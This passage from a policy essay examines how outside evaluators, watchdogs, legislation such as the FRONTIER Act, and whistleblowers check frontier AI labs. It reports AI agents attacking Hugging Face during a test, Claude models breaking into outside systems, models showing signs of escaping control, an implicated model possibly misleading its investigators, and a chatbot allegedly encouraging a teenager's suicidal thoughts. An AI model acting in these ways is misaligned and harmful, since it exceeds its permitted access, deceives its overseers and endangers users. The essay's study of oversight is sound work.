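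But the argument also assumes that China would race ahead whatever the United States did, and China's policy makes this less certain. Since 2023, Chinese companies have had to pass a security assessment before offering many generative AI services to the public, a form of the compulsory preclearance that Trump's order disclaims. On 3 November 2026, the country's economic planning agency said it would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, as ifeng reported in *China fits AI with a "safety valve"*.

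That month *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published an essay titled *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* It warned that frontier models already showed signs of escaping human control and that an intelligence explosion could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, called this the strongest language on the subject in such an authoritative Chinese publication.

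An essay has no legal force, and planned standards may turn out to be weak. Much of China's existing review checks for political content and does nothing to stop a model from escaping its developers' control. Chinese officials might also want American labs to slow down while Chinese labs catch up. Even so, the warnings are evidence against the view that China will accept any risk to win. An agreement between the American and Chinese governments may therefore be possible, if each can check that the other is keeping it.

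### Whether outside critics are a distraction

If states alone can forbid a release, one could argue that Olah asked the wrong people for help, and that campaigners and bishops should put all their effort into getting good laws passed. Open letters and meetings with labs take time away from that work. Friendly scrutiny may even do harm if it lets a lab say that it already listens to its critics and does not need regulating.

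The events of 2026 give this objection some support. The number of incidents at OpenAI became public because an attorney general was investigating, and Anthropic's models went offline because of a government letter. No encyclical or opinion column had a comparable effect. The objection also seems right about priorities, since a group that can either help pass a law on incident reporting or publish another statement of concern should usually work on the law.

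However, it treats "the government" as one body with one aim, and in 2026 different parts of American government had different aims. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws, while California was preparing to enforce one. The White House opposed regulation in principle but intervened company by company without clear rules, a combination that Axios' *AI+ Government* calls a "shadow AI policy". Congress had bills before it but had not passed a general law on frontier AI. One bill, the FRONTIER Act, would rely on licensed private bodies to check the labs, so even a stronger state might need outsiders to do some of the checking.

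When parts of a government disagree, outsiders can take evidence from one part to another. A state attorney general can use what a journalist or former employee has found. California's complaint quotes a warning from current and former OpenAI staff about losing control of AI. It also says OpenAI learned of its agents' attack from the victim, Hugging Face. California had much stronger powers than the staff or Hugging Face, but it needed to know there was something to investigate.

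Outsiders can also press the government to disclose what it keeps secret. Protect Democracy's lawsuit had not produced the framework by December, but it had made the government list what it was withholding and give a legal reason for each record. The public learned that the framework is seven pages long and that officials were telling labs by email who could have early access. This is a small gain, and a judge may never order more, but Congress can ask better questions once it knows that these documents exist. A lab that had seen the framework would have little reason to annoy the government by publishing it.

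Outsiders matter most when the government is the source of the pressure. In the Defense Department dispute, the government pushed a lab to give up limits on surveillance and weapons, and a stronger government would have pushed harder. A law giving federal officials more power over the labs would not have protected those limits unless it also restrained the officials. Courts provided some of that restraint. Outside critics could also help by telling the public what the department was asking for and supporting a lab that refused for good reasons.

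They would also have to judge whether the lab's reasons were good, since a company can call almost any commercial preference a matter of conscience. This is hard when the contract is secret and the lab describes its own conduct. A critic who automatically sided with either the lab or the state would not help.

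## Independent evaluators and auditors

Premise 4 is that outsiders can be independent and informed enough to judge what labs do. Premise 5 is that their judgement changes what labs do. Technical outsiders probably have the best chance of meeting both conditions, because an evaluator that reads a lab's internal records can check claims that a journalist or a bishop would have to take on trust. But evaluators usually need the lab's permission to get access, so they may be reluctant to annoy it.

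### What makes a checker independent

People often call an evaluator independent when they only mean that the lab doesn't own it. An accountancy firm belongs to its partners and not to the company whose books it checks, but it can still lose the account by being difficult. Independence is easier to judge as six separate questions:

- Who chooses the checker? A lab that makes the choice can look for somebody lenient and drop anybody who proves awkward.
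- Who pays? A checker that lives on a lab's fees has a reason to keep the lab happy. Free computing power or the prospect of a job can have a similar effect.
- What may the checker see? If the lab selects the evidence, an honest checker can still reach the wrong conclusion.
- Who sets the scope? A lab can keep a checker away from its worst problem by asking about a smaller one.
- Who may publish? A finding that the lab can suppress may help its managers, but nobody else learns anything from it.
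- What follows a bad finding? If nothing follows, a lab can comfortably put up with the most independent checker in the world.

*Assessing AI* (2025), from the digital rights group the Center for Democracy and Technology, argues that an effective assessment needs a clear goal, and a scope and degree of independence that suit it. A lab that wants to find faults before a launch can reasonably use a friendly contractor, but someone deciding whether to believe the lab's claim that the launch was safe needs an evaluator the lab can't steer.

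### The Gujarat experiment

Good evidence on whether it matters who chooses and pays an auditor comes from Indian factories. For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, a heavily industrial state. Since 1996, plants there with high pollution potential had needed a yearly audit. Each plant hired and paid its own auditor, who visited three times a year, measured air and water pollution, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator.

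The rules of this system were sensible. Auditors needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certificates every two years. An audit firm could not check the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could ban a firm that filed false reports. Yet the regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers that the reports were unreliable. Plants paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit on average, but a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, so some auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

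The experiment covered all 473 eligible plants around Ahmedabad and Surat. Of these, 233 were randomly assigned to a reformed system and 240 stayed in the old one.

| | Old system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| Choice of auditor | The plant chose | The researchers assigned one at random |
| Payment | From the plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | From a central pool, at a fixed 45,000 rupees in the first year |
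| Re-checks | Very little oversight | Engineering colleges measured a random 20% of readings again |
| Reward for accuracy | None | In the second year, pay ranged from 35,000 to 52,500 rupees depending on accuracy |
| Readings falsely reported as within the legal limit | 29% | About 5% |

The researchers also measured false reporting in the old system by sending the colleges to some of its plants, without warning the auditors that this could happen. The results were especially bad for fine particles in factory smoke, where auditors reported that 7% of plants were above the limit and the colleges found that 59% were. The auditors had 73% of their readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit, compared with 19% for the colleges. An invented reading in that range would pass without looking suspiciously clean.

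The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but some cheating seems to have continued. Auditors in the reformed system still reported 39% of their particle readings as just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges.

Some audit firms worked in both systems at once. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance in the reformed system, where the plant was not the customer. Firms that shaded their reports in the old system told the truth much more often in the reformed one, so the reform did not work simply by attracting more honest firms.

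About six months after the last audits, average pollution from plants in the reformed group was 0.21 standard deviations lower than in the other group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The readings varied so much that, for one common measure of organic waste in water, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the legal limit of 30.

Most of the fall was in water pollution, and the drop in air pollution could be due to chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the improvement came almost entirely from the dirtiest plants, many of which presumably still exceeded the limits afterwards. Duflo and colleagues explain this by how the regulator used its powers, which gave the dirtiest plants the most to fear from an accurate audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off a plant's utilities in more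 than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

The fall in pollution in the experiment depends partly on a few extremely dirty plants, and shrinks to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations if the researchers cap the highest readings. They also introduced the reforms together, so they can't say how much each contributed, though reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus mattered. Two years may also be too short to see whether the colleges would eventually collude with the auditors.

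### What carries over to AI

The result about audit firms should carry over fairly well to AI evaluators, because it depends on how people respond to losing a customer, which isn't specific to pollution. It suggests that it is more useful to ask who can dismiss an evaluator than whether the evaluator has good values. Gujarat's experience is also a reason for caution about professional codes and certificates, which did little good while the plants hired their own auditors.

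The re-checks are much harder to copy for AI models. Gujarat had a legal limit of 150 milligrams of particles per cubic metre, and a second team could take the same measurement at the same chimney ten days later. There is no agreed unit for how likely a model is to deceive its developer, so two competent evaluators could disagree about the same model without either being dishonest. Paying evaluators for matching a second opinion might teach them to guess what the other evaluator will say.

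In Gujarat, 42 audit firms took part in the first year, but few organisations can assess a frontier lab, and many people with the necessary skills have worked at one or might like to. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments where an auditor must spend a lot of time learning a client's affairs, which seems right for AI. Outside inspection is also riskier for a lab, which could lose valuable secrets, than for a textile plant.

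Most importantly for premise 5, Gujarat's auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off a plant's electricity. An AI evaluator usually reports to the lab and the public, so we shouldn't expect accurate reports alone to change a lab's conduct in a similar way.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, publishes the terms of its work in unusual detail. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), two METR staff and a colleague from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, over three visits, studying the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July. METR took no fee, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000, which it spent on the investigation.

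OpenAI and METR agreed on seven questions to investigate. Six resembled questions that METR had already published as suitable for such investigations. The seventh, which OpenAI requested, was whether the test that the agents were taking had contributed to their behaviour. The question is reasonable, although a yes would shift some of the blame from the models to the test. The agreement left out how training had produced the behaviour and whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder reports that METR wants a full investigation of such incidents to cover both, and accepts that this could take weeks or months.

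OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts of the agents' work, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. METR pointed out gaps, and OpenAI responded with a broader set, which brought the total to about 1,300. To test whether the set was complete, METR took 100 random messages that the agents had sent each other and looked for the agent that wrote each one. It concluded that it had transcripts from the agents responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages. Testing the set this way is much better than accepting the lab's assurance that nothing is missing.

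Other parts of the investigation did rest on trust. METR could not query the main model involved or retrieve data directly from OpenAI's systems, and it relied on OpenAI's statement that the transcripts were unedited, though it saw no sign of editing. There was also far too much text for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack. METR says it can't rule out that the model misled them.

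OpenAI could remove non-public information from the published report. METR had secured the right to describe the scope and terms of its work, and says that, except where the report notes it, OpenAI removed nothing else important to METR's conclusions.

METR says in a footnote that it knew its report might discourage labs from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction. Few organisations would have admitted this, and METR stands by its substantive conclusions. But refusing a fee does not solve the problem that Gujarat's auditors faced when they risked losing a customer, because METR could still lose its access. An evaluator that cares about the public may feel this pressure quite strongly, because it believes that its access does good. Its reasoning can come to resemble a lab's belief that it must stay at the front because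 somebody worse would replace it.

### METR's work at Anthropic

METR's terms at Anthropic changed considerably within a few weeks. In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions.

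In November METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. This time, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it contained confidential information that could help other AI developers. METR was free to share its main conclusions and to describe the missing evidence in general terms.

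The shallow review was published in full, but the deep one was published with most of its best evidence removed. This will probably keep happening, because the information that tells an evaluator most about a lab is often what a competitor would most like to know. Race pressure therefore affects scrutiny as well as safety, since it gives even a cooperative lab a good reason to hide things. Readers of the November assessment have to trust METR's judgement instead of Anthropic's. That is an improvement, because METR has less to gain from a reassuring answer, but other experts still can't check its reasoning.

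METR does disagree with the labs it reviews. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought those models could plausibly have already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. The review came out on 5 November, almost four months later. That was too late to affect decisions Anthropic had already made about those models, though the disagreement can still improve the next risk report.

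A further investigation has more generous terms. Anthropic signed an agreement for METR to examine four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during security tests. METR gets eight weeks, which it and Anthropic can extend, and transcripts from outside the period of the incidents. The agreement also permits staff to share confidential information. METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December.

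Preparing for this investigation led Anthropic to find a fourth incident. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts and reported three incidents. While collecting transcripts to give to METR, it noticed a set that its search had missed, and found the fourth incident there. It then widened its search to about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. Anthropic also withdrew its first explanation, that the incidents were closer to operational failures, after its own research led it to conclude that its models had reasoned in a biased way and acted recklessly. METR can't take credit for that change, but the discovery of the fourth incident is evidence for premise 5, because people look through their files more carefully when somebody else is about to read them.

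### Assurance levels

Anyone told that a lab has passed an audit needs to know how thorough the audit was. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the first level, auditors examine particular systems for a limited time and rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the second, they see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine the organisation as well as its models. The third and fourth levels move towards continuous checking, and a fourth-level audit should work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditors.

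Brundage and colleagues want the first level to be a baseline for frontier developers and the second to be a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. The higher levels need methods that don't exist yet. The proposal is sensible, but without those methods, a lab determined to mislead its auditors could probably do so for some time.

METR's work at OpenAI does not fit neatly into one level. It lasted only six days, as expected at the first level, but the investigators read raw records that many auditors would never see. METR also had no standard to compare OpenAI with, so its work was more an investigation than an audit. The levels measure confidence in the answer, and even a very confident answer to a narrow question may leave out what the public most needs to know.

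### Who and what the FRONTIER Act would cover

All these arrangements depend on a lab's consent. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (H.R. 9925, 2026) would make outside checking compulsory for the biggest labs in the United States, and a developer's duties would grow with its size.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations | Publish a report with each new model, and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
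| Large frontier | Also has revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion over three years | Publish and follow a safety framework, and hire a yearly compliance auditor |
| Very large frontier | Has revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion over three years | Retain an independent verification organisation (IVO) |

Anthropic earned more than three times the top revenue threshold in a single quarter of 2026. But a lab needs an IVO only if it passes both tests. A company that spent $20 billion on training and sold almost nothing would not need one, even if its models were the most dangerous in the country. The Commerce Department could raise the thresholds by regulation, but the text gives it no power to lower them.

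An independent verification organisation (IVO) is a private body that the government licenses to check labs. An applicant would submit a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, setting out its tests, methods and staff qualifications, and would have to show that it was independent of the AI industry. The Under Secretary would write detailed rules on conflicts of interest and require IVOs to report where their money comes from. An IVO could lose its licence if it departed from its plan, lost its independence, let its methods become obsolete, or verified models that turned out to be inadequately protected.

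The lab would choose its own IVO from the licensed ones. The bill doesn't set the fee or specify who must pay it, though presumably the lab would. The bill is stricter about the separate yearly compliance audit, where it forbids the lab to make payment depend on the results and bars the lab and the auditor from having a financial interest in each other. The Under Secretary's rules could extend both bans to IVOs, but the bill doesn't require this.

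IVOs would have a much wider job than the compliance auditors, who would check whether a lab follows its own framework. An IVO would judge whether the framework, and the lab's management and safeguards, are good enough. This would address a weakness in California's law, under which a lab can avoid trouble by promising very little. IVOs would also cover models that a lab uses only internally. They would have a right of access to the unredacted records, staff and systems they reasonably needed, and would have to disclose any important limits on their access.

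Under the bill, evaluators would apply a strange standard, accepting a lab's precautions if a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The bill defines that risk as a foreseeable and material chance that the model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. An expert on biological weapons may be able to estimate the danger, but has no special authority to decide how much danger a cheaper medicine is worth. The bill would leave this large moral question to a technical contractor chosen by the lab.

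### Reports and penalties under the bill

The bill's publication rules are among its best parts. At least every six months, the IVO would send its report to the Under Secretary and the lab at the same time, so the lab couldn't negotiate the wording before the government saw it. The lab would have 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. It could redact trade secrets and security details but would have to explain why. Federal and state attorneys general could ask the Under Secretary to review redactions that seemed excessive. METR had no official to ask for such a review when Anthropic redacted its evidence.

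A bad report has weaker consequences. The lab would have to say what it intended to do about the IVO's recommendations, and the IVO would give an opinion on whether that was enough. A lab could be fined up to $1 million a day for refusing access or failing to publish, but the bill sets no fine for rejecting the recommendations unless later regulations make some of them compulsory.

If the risk of catastrophe were imminent, however, the IVO would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could suspend the model's development, release or internal use. Disobeying would cost up to $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison for up to ten years. The Secretary would have to give written reasons for a final order, and the lab could challenge the order in court. The bill would also make this process the only lawful way for the federal government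 to restrict a model on grounds of imminent catastrophic risk. A letter like the one that took Anthropic's models offline in June would therefore be unenforceable if it rested on that ground.

The bill would stop states from setting their own rules for AI developers on transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. This would probably displace much of what California and New York have passed. In return, state attorneys general could receive the federal reports and sue labs that broke the federal rules. The bill would also close the gap in California's law by treating any loss of control over a frontier model as a critical incident, even if no one is hurt.

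Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The House sent the bill to two committees the same day, and it had gone no further by early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

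OpenAI has partly endorsed this approach. A lab could support it because outside checking would reassure the public, or because one federal law is easier to comply with than several state laws. A lab's general support is therefore weak evidence of how strict the system would be. It would be more informative to know whether the lab would still support the bill if somebody else chose its IVO.

### Regulatory markets

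The idea behind IVOs goes back to Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, who later co-founded Anthropic. They proposed "regulatory markets" in a 2019 paper and developed the idea in *Regulatory Markets: The Future of AI Governance* (2023). In their scheme, a government decides what result it wants and licenses private regulators to achieve it. Every company in the industry must buy the services of one of these regulators, but can choose which. The government checks the results and withdraws the licence of a regulator that fails.

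Hadfield and Clark think that governments lack the skills and speed to write detailed rules for AI, and that competition would reward private regulators for finding better and cheaper methods. Fathom, an organisation that supports the FRONTIER Act, similarly describes the bill as a way to build a competitive marketplace of verifiers.

This could work well where the government can measure the result. With self-driving cars, for example, it could set a maximum number of serious crashes per million miles and close down any private regulator whose clients exceeded it. Private regulators would then compete on how to prevent crashes. But a government can't compare verifiers by counting catastrophes, because it hopes there will be none. A careless verifier and an excellent one could have identical records for ten years. The Under Secretary would mostly have to judge IVOs by their methods, which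 requires much of the expertise that the government is assumed to lack.

### Whether verifiers would grow lenient

If a lab can choose its verifier and the government can't easily tell good verifiers from bad, verifiers may compete by being lenient. This is roughly what happened with credit rating agencies, which judge how likely a borrower is to repay. The borrower or the bank selling the debt usually pays for the rating. Before the 2008 financial crisis, the agencies gave their highest ratings to many mortgage investments that later collapsed.

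Duflo and colleagues cite two studies suggesting that the fees are part of the reason. In one, a team that monitored existing investments judged them more accurately than a team in the same agency that was closer to the business side. The other compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by the companies and one by investors. The gap was larger when the agency paid by the companies had more business at stake.

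Verifiers have some reason to protect their reputations, as defenders of the market can point out, because a certificate from one known to be lenient would impress nobody. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation gives auditors better incentives in markets with few firms. But the rating agencies were few, famous and very old, and their reputations did not prevent the failure.

A licence that the government can take away gives verifiers another reason to be honest. A simple made-up calculation shows why it may not be enough in AI. Suppose each client brings a verifier the same yearly profit, P. An honest bad report makes the client leave with probability r, so honesty costs rP on average. If the verifier is lenient, a re-check catches it with probability q, and it loses its licence and all n of its clients. Leniency therefore costs qnP on average, and honesty pays only if

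qn > r.

If leniency has a one-in-five chance of being detected, as in Gujarat, and an angry client has an even chance of leaving, an independent verification organization (IVO) needs at least three clients before honesty is more profitable than leniency. If only six labs are large enough to need an IVO, no more than two IVOs can have three clients each. If five or six IVOs competed, most would have only one client, and they would risk more by angering that client than by being lenient and getting caught by the government.

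The bill would also make a licensed IVO immune from lawsuits over catastrophes involving models it had assessed, except where its wilful misconduct caused death or serious injury. There is a decent argument for this, since no small organisation could insure itself against a trillion-dollar disaster, and without immunity perhaps none would apply for a licence. But an IVO whose bad work fell short of wilful misconduct would then face losing its licence as the main penalty.

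Financial reforms have mostly tried to limit the harm from letting clients choose and pay their evaluators, without ending the practice. In 2008 New York's attorney general got rating agencies to agree to upfront payment, so that they would be paid even if the client disliked the rating. Laws passed in 2002 and 2010 restricted what else auditors and rating agencies could sell to the companies they judged. Three former heads of the US financial regulator wanted companies to change auditors at fixed intervals, but Congress did not adopt this in 2002. In 2010 the Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to certain investments, but the final law ordered a study of the idea instead. Duflo and colleagues wrote in 2013 that they knew of no market that had fundamentally changed auditors' incentives.

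In the calculation, assignment has a larger effect than any of these. If a lab can't dismiss its verifier, r falls to zero, and even a small chance of detection is enough to make honesty the better choice. The bill already includes some of the necessary provisions. The Under Secretary could order a new assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, which is similar to Gujarat's re-checks. Congress's auditors would report every year on whether IVOs were really independent. The bill would also charge large developers a fee to cover the cost of registering them, and Congress could use a similar fee to pay IVOs from a common pool.

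Labs would object that a randomly assigned verifier might not understand their systems, or might have ties to a competitor. Assigning a verifier for several years would give it time to learn a lab's systems. A lab could also keep the right to reject a verifier for a stated reason, as long as it didn't choose the replacement.

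## Watchdog groups, the press, whistleblowers and lawsuits

Most campaigners and journalists have no agreement with a lab and can't read its internal records. This gives them an advantage over METR, because they have no access to lose. But they have to judge a lab from public documents, leaks and court filings, which makes premise 4 harder to satisfy. Premise 5 is also harder to satisfy, because a campaign group can't order a lab to do anything, so its findings matter only if customers, employees, officials or judges act on them.

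### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on large-scale risks from technology, gives AI companies school grades for safety. For the newest edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), staff gathered evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and sorted it into 37 indicators in six areas, such as risk assessment and governance. Most of the evidence came from public documents, and a 35-question survey of the companies filled some gaps. Seven outside experts then graded the companies in the areas they knew best, deciding for themselves how much each indicator mattered, and the institute averaged their grades.

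Anthropic came first with a C+ (2.66, on a scale where an A is 4.0). OpenAI (2.28) and Google DeepMind (2.01) got a C, Meta a D+, and the Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud a D−. The other three, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, failed. The best grade for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities, was a D+.

Small changes between editions mean very little. OpenAI fell from a C+ to a C, missing the higher grade by 0.02 points. The institute had also added a reviewer and two indicators, on safety incidents and military work, so a company's grade could fall without any change in its conduct. Large gaps are more informative, although Mistral told Axios that the method penalises companies whose customers can download a model and add their own safety controls (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*, 2026).

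A bigger problem is that the institute can't verify what companies tell it, and says it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It can't grade how well a lab protects its models from theft, because labs rarely disclose this. A secretive lab may therefore get a worse grade than an equally careful lab that publishes more. This puts useful pressure on labs to be open, but the grades then partly measure openness instead of safety.

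The survey does give outsiders facts they would not otherwise have. OpenAI disclosed that its own staff had been using a model widely for some time before outside testing finished. The period before outsiders finish testing deserves attention because the agents that attacked Hugging Face were in an internal test.

It is unclear whether the labs have responded to their grades. Five of the nine answered the survey, but xAI failed to answer for the first time since the first edition. Max Tegmark told Axios that the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", though as the institute's chair he is not a neutral witness. One visible change is that Anthropic now has a published whistleblowing policy, a year after the summer 2025 edition found that only OpenAI had one. But a California law on whistleblowing took effect in between, so the Index may have had nothing to do with the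 change.

The grades seem to have achieved little on pausing, the most expensive question. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all weakened or dropped pledges to pause. Reviewers criticised Anthropic's retreat especially sharply, but it kept its C+ and first place, so a company that only wanted to rank first would have had no reason to keep its pledge.

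### Tracking broken promises

The Midas Project, a watchdog non-profit, checks whether AI companies keep their promises. This is easier than judging how safe a company is, because the company has already set the standard for itself. In February 2025 the group published a tracker of the commitments companies made at a 2024 summit in Seoul, and it now runs a dashboard of changes to the companies' safety policies.

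Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* describes some of the group's findings. In August 2025, xAI promised not to deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on an honesty test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9% and said the limit did not apply to coding models. A later model scored 49%, just under the limit, though a single score isn't proof of anything.

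In February 2026, Google updated a reasoning mode that scored more than twice as high on a hard puzzle test as the model Google said it ran on. Google's safety policy promised new evaluations after a material increase in performance. When the Midas Project emailed Google's press office to ask for them, a spokesperson said the older model's evaluations applied. After a second email, the spokesperson added that Google had run further safety tests, but the company did not share the results.

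The group's accusation against OpenAI that month could have had legal consequences, because California's SB 53 makes a lab's safety framework binding. OpenAI had rated a new coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project said this rating required safeguards against a model deceiving or sabotaging its developers, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were only for models that could also work independently for long periods. OpenAI thought its model could not do this, but admitted it had no definitive way to measure it.

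An outsider can read the framework as well as OpenAI can, and a company that finds its own rule ambiguous should clarify it before release. The other half of the dispute depends on the model's capabilities, which the Midas Project couldn't test as thoroughly as OpenAI could. The attorney general's office would neither confirm nor deny that it was investigating, so the accusation had no visible legal result.

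The critics had a stronger case in July, after the Hugging Face attack. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project and Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety laws, told Fortune (2026) that the model involved seemed to have reached the "Critical" level in OpenAI's framework. OpenAI gave that rating to a different model, Astra, in September. Johnston and Calvin could make a serious judgement from public documents only because the attack had already revealed what the model could do.

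Comparing a lab's published documents won't catch lenient measurement of its models. Gallagher quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original policy and says it created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky does not think Anthropic gave in and made unreasonable decisions, but if it had, its published documents would probably have looked much the same.

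Gallagher also reports that shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner framework to satisfy the law and left its detailed promises in its voluntary policy. If so, California probably could never have enforced Anthropic's old promises to pause, and the February rewrite reduced the state's enforcement power less than it first appears.

A good record of keeping promises is also weak evidence that the promises were adequate. Wang, Huang and colleagues scored 16 companies on eight commitments they had made to the White House in 2023, again using public information. The average score was 54%, and OpenAI scored highest at 83.3%. That score is compatible with OpenAI's C in the Index because the Index's reviewers asked for much more than the White House had.

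### The Gender Shades studies

The best measurement of how public naming affects AI companies comes from an older technology, programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. *Gender Shades* (2018), by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial programs from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Megvii on pictures of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The programs made almost no mistakes with lighter-skinned men but got between a fifth and a third of darker-skinned women wrong. The researchers published the results with the companies' names.

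Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 and added two companies that the first study had not named. They published the results in *Actionable Auditing* (2019). The table gives the error rates for darker-skinned women.

| Company | Named in the first study | Error rate, 2017 | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
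| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Amazon | No | Not measured | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not measured | 22.5% |

All three named companies had improved a great deal in little more than a year, and all three did better than the two unnamed ones, Amazon and Kairos. This comparison has an obvious weakness, because nobody measured Amazon and Kairos in 2017. They might have improved just as fast from a worse start, or not at all. The named companies could also have tuned their programs to this kind of photograph. Still, it seems unlikely that all three made such large improvements at that time for unrelated reasons.

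Naming a lab that takes catastrophic risks is unlikely to have the same effect. The face recognition researchers knew the right answer for every photograph, anyone could buy access to the programs and repeat the test, and people didn't need expertise to understand a 35% error rate. Tests for catastrophic risk have no comparable set of right answers, and the riskiest model may be one that the lab hasn't released. The incentives also differ. Companies got a better product by fixing their face recognition, but a frontier lab that delays a model in response to criticism may lose money and fall behind its competitors.

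In *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (2024), Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues proposed that labs report safety tests, incidents and near misses to governments, other labs, and independent experts in universities and civil society. Only governments would see details of how a lab trains its models. The experts would get much of what they need to judge a lab, but they would have to keep sensitive material secret, so the public would have to trust them as it trusts METR.

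### Whistleblowers and the press

Without such reports, outsiders depend on employees who are willing to talk. In May 2024, Kelsey Piper of Vox revealed that OpenAI had required departing staff to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise the company. Those who refused could lose shares they had already earned, and those who signed could not mention the agreement. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who had left the month before, refused to sign, though he said the shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth.

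Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents that contained the threat and carried his signature. Within about a week of the first article, OpenAI had told former staff that it would not take back their shares and released most of them from the promise.

This is about as clear as evidence for premise 5 gets, because the company changed a specific policy within days and no law or regulator had required it to. But the circumstances favoured the critics. The documents established the facts. Current employees held shares under the same terms, so OpenAI risked angering the people it most needed. Dropping the policy delayed no model and cost the company very little. A claim in a leaked memo that a safety test had been too short would be easier for a lab to dispute and more expensive to act on.

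The law now gives limited protection to people like Kokotajlo. SB 53 forbids frontier developers in California from punishing certain employees for reporting a violation of SB 53 or a specific and substantial danger to public safety from a catastrophic risk. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give anyone who uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

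SB 53's whistleblower protections cover only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They exclude contractors and an engineer who notices a problem in another team, although California's general whistleblower law may help the engineer. SB 53 protects reports to the attorney general, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, but not to journalists. European law, by contrast, can protect someone who goes public after official channels have failed or when the danger is imminent.

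A company's whistleblowing policy may go further than the law requires, or it may offer little protection. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave labs credit for anonymous reporting channels and promises not to retaliate, but even the best policies scored at or near zero on how the company would investigate a report. The reviewers judged Meta's written policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing an agreement that stopped a former employee from criticising it.

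Talking to a newspaper is still risky for most staff. The press also favours stories with documents and a clear victim. A slow decline in the quality of a lab's testing has neither, and the public might never learn of it unless someone like OpenAI's David Robinson resigned over it.

### Lawsuits over chatbots and suicide

A private lawsuit can force a lab to hand over emails and test results, which a newspaper cannot do, and it can also make the lab pay damages. In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had encouraged his suicidal thoughts over months of conversations, and that OpenAI had compressed months of safety testing for GPT-4o into one week to launch it before a Google event. OpenAI has denied responsibility for his death. If a court found the testing allegation true, that would be stronger evidence for premise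 1 than OpenAI's own account of the sycophantic update.

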